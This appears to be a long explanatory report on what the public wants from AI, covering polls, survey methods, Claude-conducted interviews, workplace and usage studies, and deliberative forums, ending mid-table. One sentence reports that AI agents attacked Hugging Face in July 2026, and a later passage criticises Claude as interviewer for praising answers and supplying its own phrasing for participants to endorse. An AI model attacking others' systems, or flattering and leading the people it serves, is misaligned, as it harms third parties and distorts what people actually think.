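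Agreement bias is the tendency of some people to say yes to whatever a survey asks. It could explain why majorities called all seven benefits good reasons to develop expert-level AI and all six listed risks good reasons not to. Respondents might instead be ambivalent, since there can be good reasons on both sides. But Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI's abilities. The share who called a benefit a good reason ranged from 54% to 91% across the benefits among high scorers, but only from 54% to 68% among low scorers, as one would expect if low scorers distinguished less between the items. This is suggestive at best, because there were only about 300 low scorers.

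Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit people. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and leaves out all polls that used opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's panel is opt-in, and Anthropic's very large sample doesn't solve this problem. The official margin of error of 0.6 points covers only random sampling error, and weighting by age or education can't fully correct for other differences between people who sign up for surveys and people who don't.

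More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five of Roser's surveys, but the numbers varied with the answer options, and a middle option can make enthusiasm look rarer than it is. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle option. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

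### How fast should AI develop?

In September 2026, after AI companies had called for a slowdown, several pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI. One of them, the AP-NORC Center, interviewed 2,140 people from a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held this view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Democrats were more worried about the pace than Republicans, by 76% to 54%.

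The answers look quite different when pollsters ask in other ways. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% called slowing down a good thing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published at the end of September 2026, offered four options, including stopping. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey with only two options.

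| Poll | What respondents chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Three best ways to make AI benefit humanity, from a list | 27% picked slowing development for safety |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| The Straits Times, September 2026 | Whether a slowdown is good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
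| Labow, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

An AI company could quote the 27%, and a campaigner could add 30% and 47% to get 77%. Opinion may have changed between the polls because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the polls that produced the 27% and the 80% were taken within weeks of each other, so the wording must matter a lot. Anthropic's survey offered other remedies alongside a slowdown, such as making companies legally liable for harm, which 47% chose. The Fox News survey offered hurrying as the alternative to being careful.

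According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few Americans want to stop AI completely. This fits with Quinnipiac's 30% if people distinguish a pause for safety checks from giving up the technology.

Most of CBS's respondents also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with slowing down unless China slows too. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, but the question did not mention any downside to leading. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the world. Many people probably want both and put safety first when they can't have both, although the phrase "safely and responsibly" is easy to agree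 with.

A pollster can also mention a drawback that many respondents don't see as one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". The 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop presumably supported the standards partly because of the delay. A harder question would be whether they would accept a slowdown that delayed a cancer drug by five years.

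### Who should stay in control?

In an AP-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could have rated every goal very important, so the much lower figure for innovation suggests that they consider it less important. But "innovation" is a general word, and people who rate it lower may still care about specific benefits such as cheaper electricity.

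In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 64% of respondents thought companies should never develop superhuman AI or should do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. Only 30% said "never", whereas Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters in a September 2023 poll, commissioned by the think tank AI Policy Institute, wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Opposition hasn't necessarily softened, because the later poll let people make their approval conditional on safety. Someone who would accept superintelligence only with proof that it was safe could have supported prevention in 2023 without choosing "never" in 2025.

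The partisan divide on AI isn't stable. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and July 2026, when it surveyed 5,154 adults, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap on risk, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling it very serious. An agenda that relied on one party's enthusiasm for AI might not outlast a change of government.

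### Which tasks do people refuse to hand over?

Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would accept AI as an adviser, with 34% willing to let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole. But between 45% and 54% didn't want AI used in these decisions at all. About half the public would therefore reject the compromise discussed for government, in which AI advises and a person decides, when the decision is about an individual.

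Inexperience doesn't fully explain this caution. In the same survey, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, and 48% of daily AI users were worried about AI. The survey used an opt-in sample, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the share of people who use AI and the share who would let it make decisions is too large for this to matter.

In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult citizens, 73% said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote. Fewer said the same about giving definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans (59%) or personalised legal advice (45%). Investment advice was more acceptable, with 39% for allowing it and 34% against. Most respondents wouldn't consider talking to AI for companionship (69%) or therapy (72%).

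It is less clear what people want from AI in medicine. 54% would forbid AI tools to give medical information, even if it stopped short of a definitive diagnosis. But 30% had already got health advice from AI, and another 22% would consider it. Some people may trust themselves with this advice but want a rule to protect others. The other uses on the list could also have affected the answers. YouGov showed each respondent ten of 15 possible uses at random, and most of the 15 were similar to giving instructions for making weapons or creating sexual images of people without their consent. After seeing several of those, respondents may have been more inclined to answer "should not be allowed".

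Some people don't want AI to do tasks even when they think it does them well. In Anthropic's survey, 75% thought AI did research as well as or better than people, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in research in their own jobs. This resistance may therefore persist as the systems improve.

### Best-worst scaling

Pollsters can make people choose between goals without asking them to rank a long list. In best-worst scaling, which the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed in the 1980s, respondents see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. They repeat this with different sets until every item has appeared alongside the others. Respondents can't say yes to everything, which removes the usual form of agreement bias.

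Each answer reveals several preferences. Suppose a woman sees cheaper energy, better government, scientific discovery and curing disease, and picks curing disease as best and better government as worst. Four items make six pairs, and her two picks show which item she prefers in five of them, all except cheaper energy and scientific discovery.

The simplest way to add up the answers is the counting score:

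score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

It runs from −1, for an item that people always pick as worst, to 1, for an item that they always pick as best. Suppose 100 people each see five sets of four goals, so that each of five goals appears 400 times. With invented answers, the scores might be:

| Goal | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing disease | 260 | 20 | 0.60 |
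| Cheaper energy | 110 | 50 | 0.15 |
| Scientific discovery | 30 | 70 | −0.10 |
| Better government | 92 | 160 | −0.17 |
| Smoother trade and planning | 8 | 200 | −0.48 |

Scientific discovery and better government have similar scores, but few people feel strongly about scientific discovery, while better government has many supporters and even more opponents. Anyone who uses the method to set an agenda should look at the numbers of supporters and opponents as well as the score.

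A negative score also doesn't mean that people dislike a goal. All 100 people might welcome smoother trade and planning, even if most of them want other goals more. And the scores couldn't show whether people want AI to pursue any of these goals, because someone who opposes AI altogether still has to pick a best one.

### Conjoint experiments

People may care more about conditions, such as who runs an AI system and what it costs, than about the system's goal. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two packages of goals and conditions that vary at random, and researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

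Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* to study rules for AI. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared pairs of imaginary proposals. The proposals varied in their aim (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and where they would apply (nationally or internationally). Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

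The usual measure of a feature's influence is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For safety, it is how much more likely people are to choose a proposal when its aim is safety instead of innovation, averaged over everything else that might be in the pair. In symbols:

AMCE = E[*Y*(safety, *Z*) − *Y*(innovation, *Z*)]

Here *Y* is 1 if the respondent chooses the proposal and 0 if she doesn't. *Z* stands for the proposal's other features and the whole rival proposal, and E means the average over all respondents and all values of *Z*.

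Nobody judges the same pair with both aims, so researchers can't observe this difference for any one person. But because a computer assigns the aims at random, safety proposals and innovation proposals are alike on average in every other way. The researchers can therefore compare how often people chose each kind:

AMCE ≈ 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12

Aiming at safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win. Who wrote the rule and whether it was international mattered about a quarter as much.

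When respondents could choose between aims, they preferred safety more often than the 12-point effect suggests. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so a preference for safety couldn't affect the result. In the other 57%, respondents must have picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time to produce the 12-point effect. That 60% to 40% split is much closer than the 73% to 23% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The two surveys differ in country and wording, and respondents in this one had two other features to weigh. In addition, 39% of them failed a demanding attention check, and careless answers push any result toward an even split. An AMCE can't show whether 60% of people always want safety first or nearly everyone leans slightly that way.

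The method handles some of the problems in ordinary polls well. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, probably because they use rating scales differently. They couldn't favor every proposal when they had to choose between two. Respondents also picked the first proposal 56% of the time, whatever it contained, but the random assignment cancels this out.

### What the seven countries add

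Most of the polls above cover only Americans, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that people supported regulating AI in all seven countries they studied, with averages from 4.8 out of 7 in India to 5.6 in China. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, so people's tendency to agree with statements in surveys may have raised all of these figures.

The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China the result pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. American preferences are therefore a poor guide to the world's, particularly on who should be in charge. The samples came from online panels, and only 5% of the Indian respondents were in the lowest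 education group. Weighting made some of them count as much as 17 average respondents, so the Indian results depend heavily on a few people.

This experiment measured preferences about rules, and a person who wants safety rules might put either fusion power or better government first. A conjoint experiment with the same design could measure preferences about goals. One package might be cheaper electricity within ten years, from a company-run system that could also help hackers. The other might be faster benefit decisions within two years, from a government-run system that can do nothing else. If respondents preferred the second mostly because of who ran the system or what else it could do, a poll about only electricity and benefits would not have measured what they cared about. But respondents would still have only a few words to go on, and could not ask what would happen to someone whose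 benefit claim the system got wrong.

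## What do interviews, workplace studies and usage data add?

Multiple-choice polls can omit what someone wants most, and they don't show why people choose their answers. Interviews avoid both problems, but they take so long that few researchers have done them on a large scale. In December 2025 Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to conduct interviews. Over one week the company invited everyone with a Claude account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

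### How an AI interviewed 80,000 people

Anthropic (2025) had already tried the method on 1,250 professionals. Claude drafts an interview guide from the researchers' questions, and the researchers revise it. Claude then talks with each person for 10 to 15 minutes, asking the planned questions and adding follow-ups based on the answers. Afterwards it sorts the transcripts, and the researchers help interpret the results.

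One participant, who makes video games, posted what appears to be their own interview online as *what the ai*. Claude asked what they would choose if AI could "help you with anything in your life", and they said they wanted a partner for the technical side of 3D modelling. When Claude asked what larger hope lay behind this, the participant said they could work on their own games more often, learn faster, and stop waiting for people who are usually too busy to help.

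Claude then had to file each person under the one thing they most wanted. The game maker could plausibly count under creative expression, learning or time. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives these results:

| Main wish | Share | What people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | To leave routine tasks to AI and do more valuable work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Personal growth, better health or companionship |
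| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules and mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family and leisure |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income and economic security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on problems such as disease, poverty and climate |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | To start or expand a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | A patient teacher |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | To make games, music, films or books |

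The follow-up question about a larger hope changed many answers. People who first mentioned productivity often turned out to want something else. A Colombian office worker, for example, valued being able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. The follow-up has an advantage over a poll because it separates the goal from the means. It is also slightly leading, since few people asked about their larger hope will name a routine task such as answering email.

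### Why so few people named a social goal

Fewer than one person in ten mainly wanted AI to improve society. That group mentioned health care most often, then education, and only some of the rest mentioned goals such as repairing broken institutions. Yet 48% of Americans in Anthropic's poll put curing disease among their top three hopes.

The question explains much of the difference. Anthropic gives its wording as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and "for you" invites a personal answer. The poll gave people a list to pick from, while the interviewees had to think of their own answers. Claude recorded only one answer per interviewee, so someone who wanted both more time with her children and a cure for cancer would be counted under only one of them. Regular chatbot users may also think first of things a chatbot could do for them.

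When Claude asked the same people how AI might develop in ways that went against their vision or values, 22.3% raised jobs and the economy, 14.7% governance, and 13.1% surveillance and privacy. As in the poll, people could have several concerns counted, so these figures aren't comparable with the figures for hopes. But they suggest that the participants cared about public matters and that the question about hopes didn't bring this out.

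The line between personal and social wishes is also blurry. A software engineer in Poland, whom Anthropic quotes under societal transformation, hoped for a cure that would help a daughter with a neural disorder. An American healthcare worker, quoted under professional excellence, said AI had lifted the pressure of documentation and left more patience for nurses and families. If AI did this in every hospital, the public benefit would be as large as that of many items on the Genesis list. The 9.4% therefore shows how rarely a social goal came to mind first, but it is weak evidence of how many people would support one.

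People's wishes also differed by region. Learning was the main wish of 14% of participants in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide, and many mentioned teacher shortages or the cost of tuition. Starting a business was especially popular in Africa, where some participants saw AI as a way to do so without investors. North Americans were more likely to want help organising their lives. Nearly half of the interviews came from North America and Western Europe, and only about 2,000 came from sub-Saharan Africa, so the worldwide percentages mostly reflect richer countries.

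### Can a company's model interview its own customers?

Everyone in the study already used Claude, and most presumably liked it enough to keep using it, which probably makes the results too favourable to AI. In Anthropic's American poll, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all.

The order of the questions may also have helped, because Claude asked about hopes before concerns. According to *What do you want from AI?*, a Hybrid Horizons commentary on the study, 97.6% of participants gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. Some participants may have been tired by the time Claude asked about concerns, and others may have had none.

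A bigger problem is that Claude asked the questions, sorted the answers and helped choose the quotations. In the game maker's transcript, it praised nearly every answer. It also summed up their views in its own words, as a hope that AI would "multiply human creative output", and asked whether that sounded right. They replied, "Basically, yeah". An interviewer who does this can lead people to endorse views they didn't express themselves, and if the same model then sorts the transcripts, it may give weight to its own phrases.

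*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides some evidence on how well models sort such answers. It compared a language model with human readers at sorting written statements about AI by the values they mentioned. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people scored 0.49 with each other, and a person and the model scored 0.55. The model therefore agreed with a person about as well as another person did, although it found more values in the same text. With agreement this modest, a gap such as the one between 9.7% and 9.4% in Anthropic's table is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic could check the larger gaps by having another company's model and some human readers sort a sample of the interviews.

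It is also unclear how much the conversation added. The researchers were surprised by how openly people talked about grief and loneliness, and Hybrid Horizons suggests that people find it easier to be vulnerable with a listener who isn't a person. But a reader with experience of large surveys replied that simple open-ended questions inside a product also get very personal answers. Anthropic could test this by giving half the participants the same questions on an ordinary form.

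### Which tasks do workers want to hand over?

People may give more useful answers about work they know well than about what they would do with a magic wand. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks that people do on computers. Each worker first talked about their job in a short recorded interview. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether losing it would threaten their job, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it completely. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well the AI of early 2025 could do each task.

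Workers leaned toward automation, with an average rating above 3, for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason they gave was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they leaned toward automation for only 17.1% of tasks. One participant wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but wanted "no content creation" from it.

Workers' wishes had little to do with what AI could do. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shao and colleagues used the ratings to sort the tasks into four zones:

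| | AI can do the task | AI can't do the task well yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want AI to do it** | Green Light | R&D Opportunity |
| **Workers don't want AI to do it** | Red Light | Low Priority |

AI has improved a lot since the experts gave their ratings, so many tasks have probably moved from the right-hand column to the left. This is welcome when it turns R&D Opportunity tasks into Green Light tasks. But if workers haven't changed their minds, it also moves Low Priority tasks into the Red Light zone, where AI can do work that people would rather keep.

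Workers also wanted to stay more involved than the experts thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership between the worker and AI. However, other people also have a stake in workers' tasks. A clerk might be glad to let AI decide benefit claims, but the claimants might object. About half of Americans object to any use of AI in decisions such as hiring and parole.

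### Do start-ups and researchers work on what workers want?

To see where investment was going, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match the tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Tasks in the Red Light and Low Priority zones accounted for 41.0% of the matches, which they call a critical mismatch.

This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it sounds. If the zones divide at the middle of the rating scale, workers don't want to hand over about 54% of all tasks, so those tasks would have less than their share of the matches, at 41%. The average number of companies per task also didn't differ significantly between the zones. Start-ups therefore seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than gone against them. Each company also counts equally, whether it has two employees or two hundred, so the count doesn't show where most of the money went.

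More strikingly, the five occupations with the most matches were all in computing or business analysis, although workers in many other jobs had tasks they wanted to hand over. Research papers on AI agents were more likely to address tasks in the R&D Opportunity zone, but they too were mostly about computer science and engineering. Researchers and founders may focus on these jobs because they know them best and because the work is often easy to check automatically.

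### Is AI reaching the enjoyable tasks?

Workers in the Stanford study were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at whether AI is likely to affect those tasks anyway. They had 202 workers rate 171 tasks on 33 questions, such as whether the task felt meaningful or existed only to satisfy bureaucracy. They then had a language model imitate the workers to rate 10,131 tasks, and used patents to estimate which ones AI could plausibly do or speed up.

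AI was more likely to affect tasks that gave workers a sense of freedom or happiness, and less likely to affect tasks that depended on relationships, emotions or meeting people in person. This complicates the common hope that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people with the interesting work.

The model's ratings also linked AI to tasks that need creativity. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, this link disappeared, but the findings about freedom and happiness remained. Even so, a patent shows only that somebody has described a technology, and speeding up a task needn't make it less enjoyable. A designer who can try ten layouts in an hour might enjoy her work more, as long as she still chooses which one to use.

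Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers what AI systems for these tasks should be like. The developers tended to favour polite, strict and imaginative systems, while the workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. Developers who rely on their own sense of what users want could therefore misjudge how a system should behave, even when workers are happy to hand over the task.

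### When people propose the uses themselves

In *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun, Jiang and colleagues let 295 members of the public propose uses for future AI. Participants imagined the harms and benefits of developing their idea, and what would happen if nobody did, then decided whether it should be developed. Their ideas were mostly about personal life and society, whereas most AI development at the time focused on business. This supports the view that people think of social goals when the question isn't only about themselves.

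Participants' expectations of what would happen without the application helped predict whether they wanted it. Most polls don't measure these expectations. Someone who favours AI for electricity grids might expect blackouts without it, while someone else might expect engineers to manage well enough with ordinary software. Some participants worried about using technology on problems that need a different kind of solution.

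Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied open answers from PRISM, an earlier survey that asked 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries to describe how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truth. Some wanted every side of an argument. Others wanted claims backed by experts, and a model that satisfied them could annoy people who wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing.

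People also disagreed about whether AI should seem human. Of the 229 who brought it up, 57% wanted this and 33% were against it. People who ask for "better government" might also want different things, such as faster decisions or more chances to appeal against them.

PRISM asked people about models' behaviour, so it can't show which goals they want AI developers to pursue. Only 11 people mentioned protecting the environment, and nobody mentioned democracy, but few would think of either when writing instructions for a chatbot. The answers also averaged only about 40 words, so people may have left out things they cared about or took for granted.

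People didn't always choose what they might have been expected to want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of PRISM participants' conversations with AI models, and in two of them the user picked the answer with the most factual errors. Two cases are far too few to show how common this is, but they show that someone can choose a false answer without preferring falsehood, because the user may not know which answer is false. This is a problem for anyone who treats choices as the best guide to what people want.

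### What usage data shows

Companies have records of billions of such choices. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in the year to June 2025. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Like the interviews with Claude users, these figures suggest that people mostly want AI for everyday help.

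Anthropic compared what professionals said about their use of AI with how people used Claude. In interviews with 1,250 professionals, 65% said that AI mainly worked alongside them, and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In a separate analysis of Claude conversations, the shares were 47% and 49%, respectively. The results may differ because people like to think of themselves as being in charge, or because they edited Claude's work after the conversation ended. The professionals also weren't the same people as the users in the logs.

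Usage logs can be a poor guide to what people want most. The ten occupations whose workers were keenest on automation in the Stanford study accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in the winter of 2024–25. This may be partly because some of these occupations are small or some of their employers banned AI. Task records also contain little information about who is doing the tasks. In a follow-up to its 81,000 interviews, Anthropic mentions a landscaper who was building a music application, which would look like a programmer's work in the logs.

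The scientists Anthropic interviewed wanted AI that could suggest hypotheses and design experiments, but they didn't trust it with that work, so they mainly used it to review literature, fix code and write. A company that looked only at usage logs might conclude that scientists wanted a better writing assistant.

How often people use AI for something also doesn't show how important it is to them. Hybrid Horizons notes that emotional conversations made up only 2.9% of Claude's traffic in a 2025 analysis, while 16% of the people in the 81,000 interviews mentioned emotional support as a benefit. These can both be true. If someone has 50 conversations with Claude in a week and one is about a parent's death, that conversation is only 2% of their use, but they might value it more than the other 49.

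Anthropic has tried to fill some of these gaps. It began recording whether people used Claude for work, education or personal purposes (Anthropic, 2026), and a later report in the same series added a survey that asks what people would want from AI in an ideal world. Outsiders still can't fully check the results. In a pilot, Anthropic let independent researchers publish inconvenient findings but gave them only summaries of the conversations. This protects users' privacy, but the researchers have to trust the company's sorting.

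### People can use a product and wish it didn't exist

Even perfect usage data would not show whether people were glad to have the technology. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested whether college students were glad to have social media. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone give it up, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many students used these apps mainly to avoid being the only one without them.

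AI could trap people in a similar way through competition at work. One artist told Anthropic's interviewer that they might have to keep using generative AI "just to keep up in the marketplace". In the larger study, a French freelance software engineer said the balance between work and rest hadn't changed at all, because "you just have to run faster and faster to stay in place".

Suppose two illustrators compete for the same clients and each earns $100 a day without AI. If only one uses it, she earns $130 and the other earns $60. If both use it, prices fall and each earns $80. Each illustrator earns more by using AI whatever the other does, so both use it and end up earning $20 a day less than before. The AI company's usage logs would show two regular customers, even though each would pay up to $20 a day for neither of them to have the tool.

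This means a developer can't treat the illustrators' use of the tool as evidence that they want more of it built. To find out what they want, a researcher would have to ask how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI on their own, and how much if all their competitors gave it up too. The tool may still be good for society, because the illustrators' clients now get cheaper pictures.

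## What do people conclude after informed discussion?

Most people who answer a survey about AI have had no reason to study the subject, and they can't ask the pollster what a system would cost or whom it might harm. In a mini-public, organisers choose a small group by lot to resemble the population, and its members learn about an issue, discuss it and report what they think. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that people who speak up unprompted are often unrepresentative, and that even a good ordinary poll doesn't measure what the public would think after proper consideration. The mini-publics held on AI so far suggest that discussion changes some opinions, usually modestly. But nearly all of them dealt with how AI should behave or what rules should govern it, and very few with which goals developers should pursue.

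### From the draw to the final vote

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to measure how opinions change when people learn more. *DeliberationBench* (2026) outlines the method, which usually goes like this:

1. A polling firm surveys a sample of the population.
2. Some of these people read briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and write questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other.
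4. The experts answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. The participants answer the original survey again. Nobody asks them to reach agreement.
6. A control group answers both surveys without reading or discussing anything.

A citizens' assembly ends with proposals that the members write themselves. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes one that EPFL, a Swiss technical university, ran with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who filled in a questionnaire, 177 were willing to spend four days on the assembly. A weighted draw picked 40 of them to match the population as closely as possible on traits such as age, sex and education.

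The members spent the first weekend questioning experts and two members of parliament, and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend they cut these to five issues, set objectives for each, and drafted proposals. They settled disagreements by vote and edited the final text together on a large screen.

Their 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by people. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts, so that people would keep meeting in person. Few pollsters would have listed that as an AI policy, and the main advantage of an assembly over a poll is that members can propose such ideas themselves. The disadvantage is that nobody can compare support before and after the discussions, because the proposals didn't exist at the start. Members reported a more favourable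 view of AI at the end, but without a control group it is hard to tell whether the discussions caused this.

### What changed in Meta's forum

The largest set of published results with a control group comes from Meta. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups.

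One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Among Americans who discussed it, average support fell by 0.97 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Support also fell by about 0.37 points in the American control group, which answered the survey twice without discussing the proposal. The discussion therefore accounts for a drop of about 0.6 points, and a study without a control group would have overstated its effect by more than half.

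Most opinions moved less than this. Chang and colleagues compared participants' changes in opinion with the control group's on 36 questions in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of them, while chance alone would produce about seven. With around 400 participants per country, smaller shifts could have gone undetected. Chang and colleagues also point out that it is informative when an opinion stays the same after a weekend of hearing counterarguments.

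Some participants changed their minds about practical details. Before the forum, 34% of American participants wanted chatbots to remind users in every reply that they were talking to a machine. Afterwards 19% did, and more favoured occasional reminders. The share of participants who were positive about AI's impact also rose in all four countries, including from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. These figures only compare answers before and after the forum, and many participants tried a chatbot for the first time in between, so the discussions may not have caused all of the change.

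Averages can hide a lot of movement. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion and 8, 5 and 2 afterwards. The average and the spread haven't changed, but two people have swapped sides. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for this kind of reshuffling with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of people in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

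This simple version leaves out ties. It equals 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else, and −1 in the example. The correlation was lower among participants than in the control group on 93% of questions in Meta's 2023 forum, and on 97% in an earlier Meta forum on virtual worlds. On most questions, then, people who discussed the issues changed places relative to one another more than the control group did, which moving together toward the middle would not explain.

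In a third event, on political and climate reforms, Goyal and colleagues found some evidence that people changed their minds for good reasons, which reshuffling alone doesn't prove. Groups tended to move toward the side that more of their members had argued for, and this link was stronger where people gave better justifications, but not where they raised new arguments. However, the event had no control group, and the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations.

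### Exercises that come closer to choosing goals

Researchers have asked people in a few exercises which uses of AI they would accept. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a deliberative poll, with a control group, on using AI to decide where refugees should live, to help run a welfare-to-work programme and to inform parole decisions. After learning how each system would work, participants were more supportive of using AI overall. About half of the Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted no AI in decisions such as parole, and the poll suggests that some of them might become less opposed if they had more information. Learning about a case like Robodebt might instead increase their opposition.

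Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents that involved six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and 503 people from the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if agents needed approval before finalising an action. This helps developers by identifying a condition that would change people's answers, which a yes-or-no poll can't do. But the announcement gives no percentages, so readers can't tell how many participants held these views.

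The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asks the broadest question: "What do you want from the future of artificial intelligence?" In one answer on its website, a Moroccan man wants companies to stop planting beliefs in people's minds for their own benefit. The project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* says it collects answers from thousands of people in more than 70 countries. According to its *Global Dialogues*, the project publishes the data and plans to keep asking over time. Researchers could eventually use the results to separate lasting wishes from reactions to the news. However, people type these answers online, so the answers are closer to the wishes that Anthropic's interviewer collected than to judgements made after a weekend of briefings.

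### Polis and statements that both sides accept

Polis is an online tool that lets thousands of people take part without meeting. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which prevents most quarrels but also gives them little chance to explain their views.

The software groups people who vote alike. It counts agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Suppose four people vote on whether AI should help run the electricity grid and whether it should advise parole boards. Ana votes (1, −1), Ben (1, 0), Chloe (−1, 1) and Dev (−1, 1). On a graph, Ana and Ben are close together and far from Chloe and Dev, so the software puts them in two groups.

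Nobody could draw this graph for hundreds of statements, so Polis places everyone on a flat map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which votes differ most. It then picks starting centres for the groups, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

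A bridging statement is one that people in otherwise opposed groups support. For each group, Polis estimates the share that agrees as (agreeing votes + 1)/(all votes + 2), and then multiplies the shares together. The added numbers stop a statement with a single vote from getting a perfect score. Here is an invented example with 78 people in one group and 18 in the other:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall | Bridging score |
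|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should help run the electricity grid | 71 of 78 | 3 of 18 | 77% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
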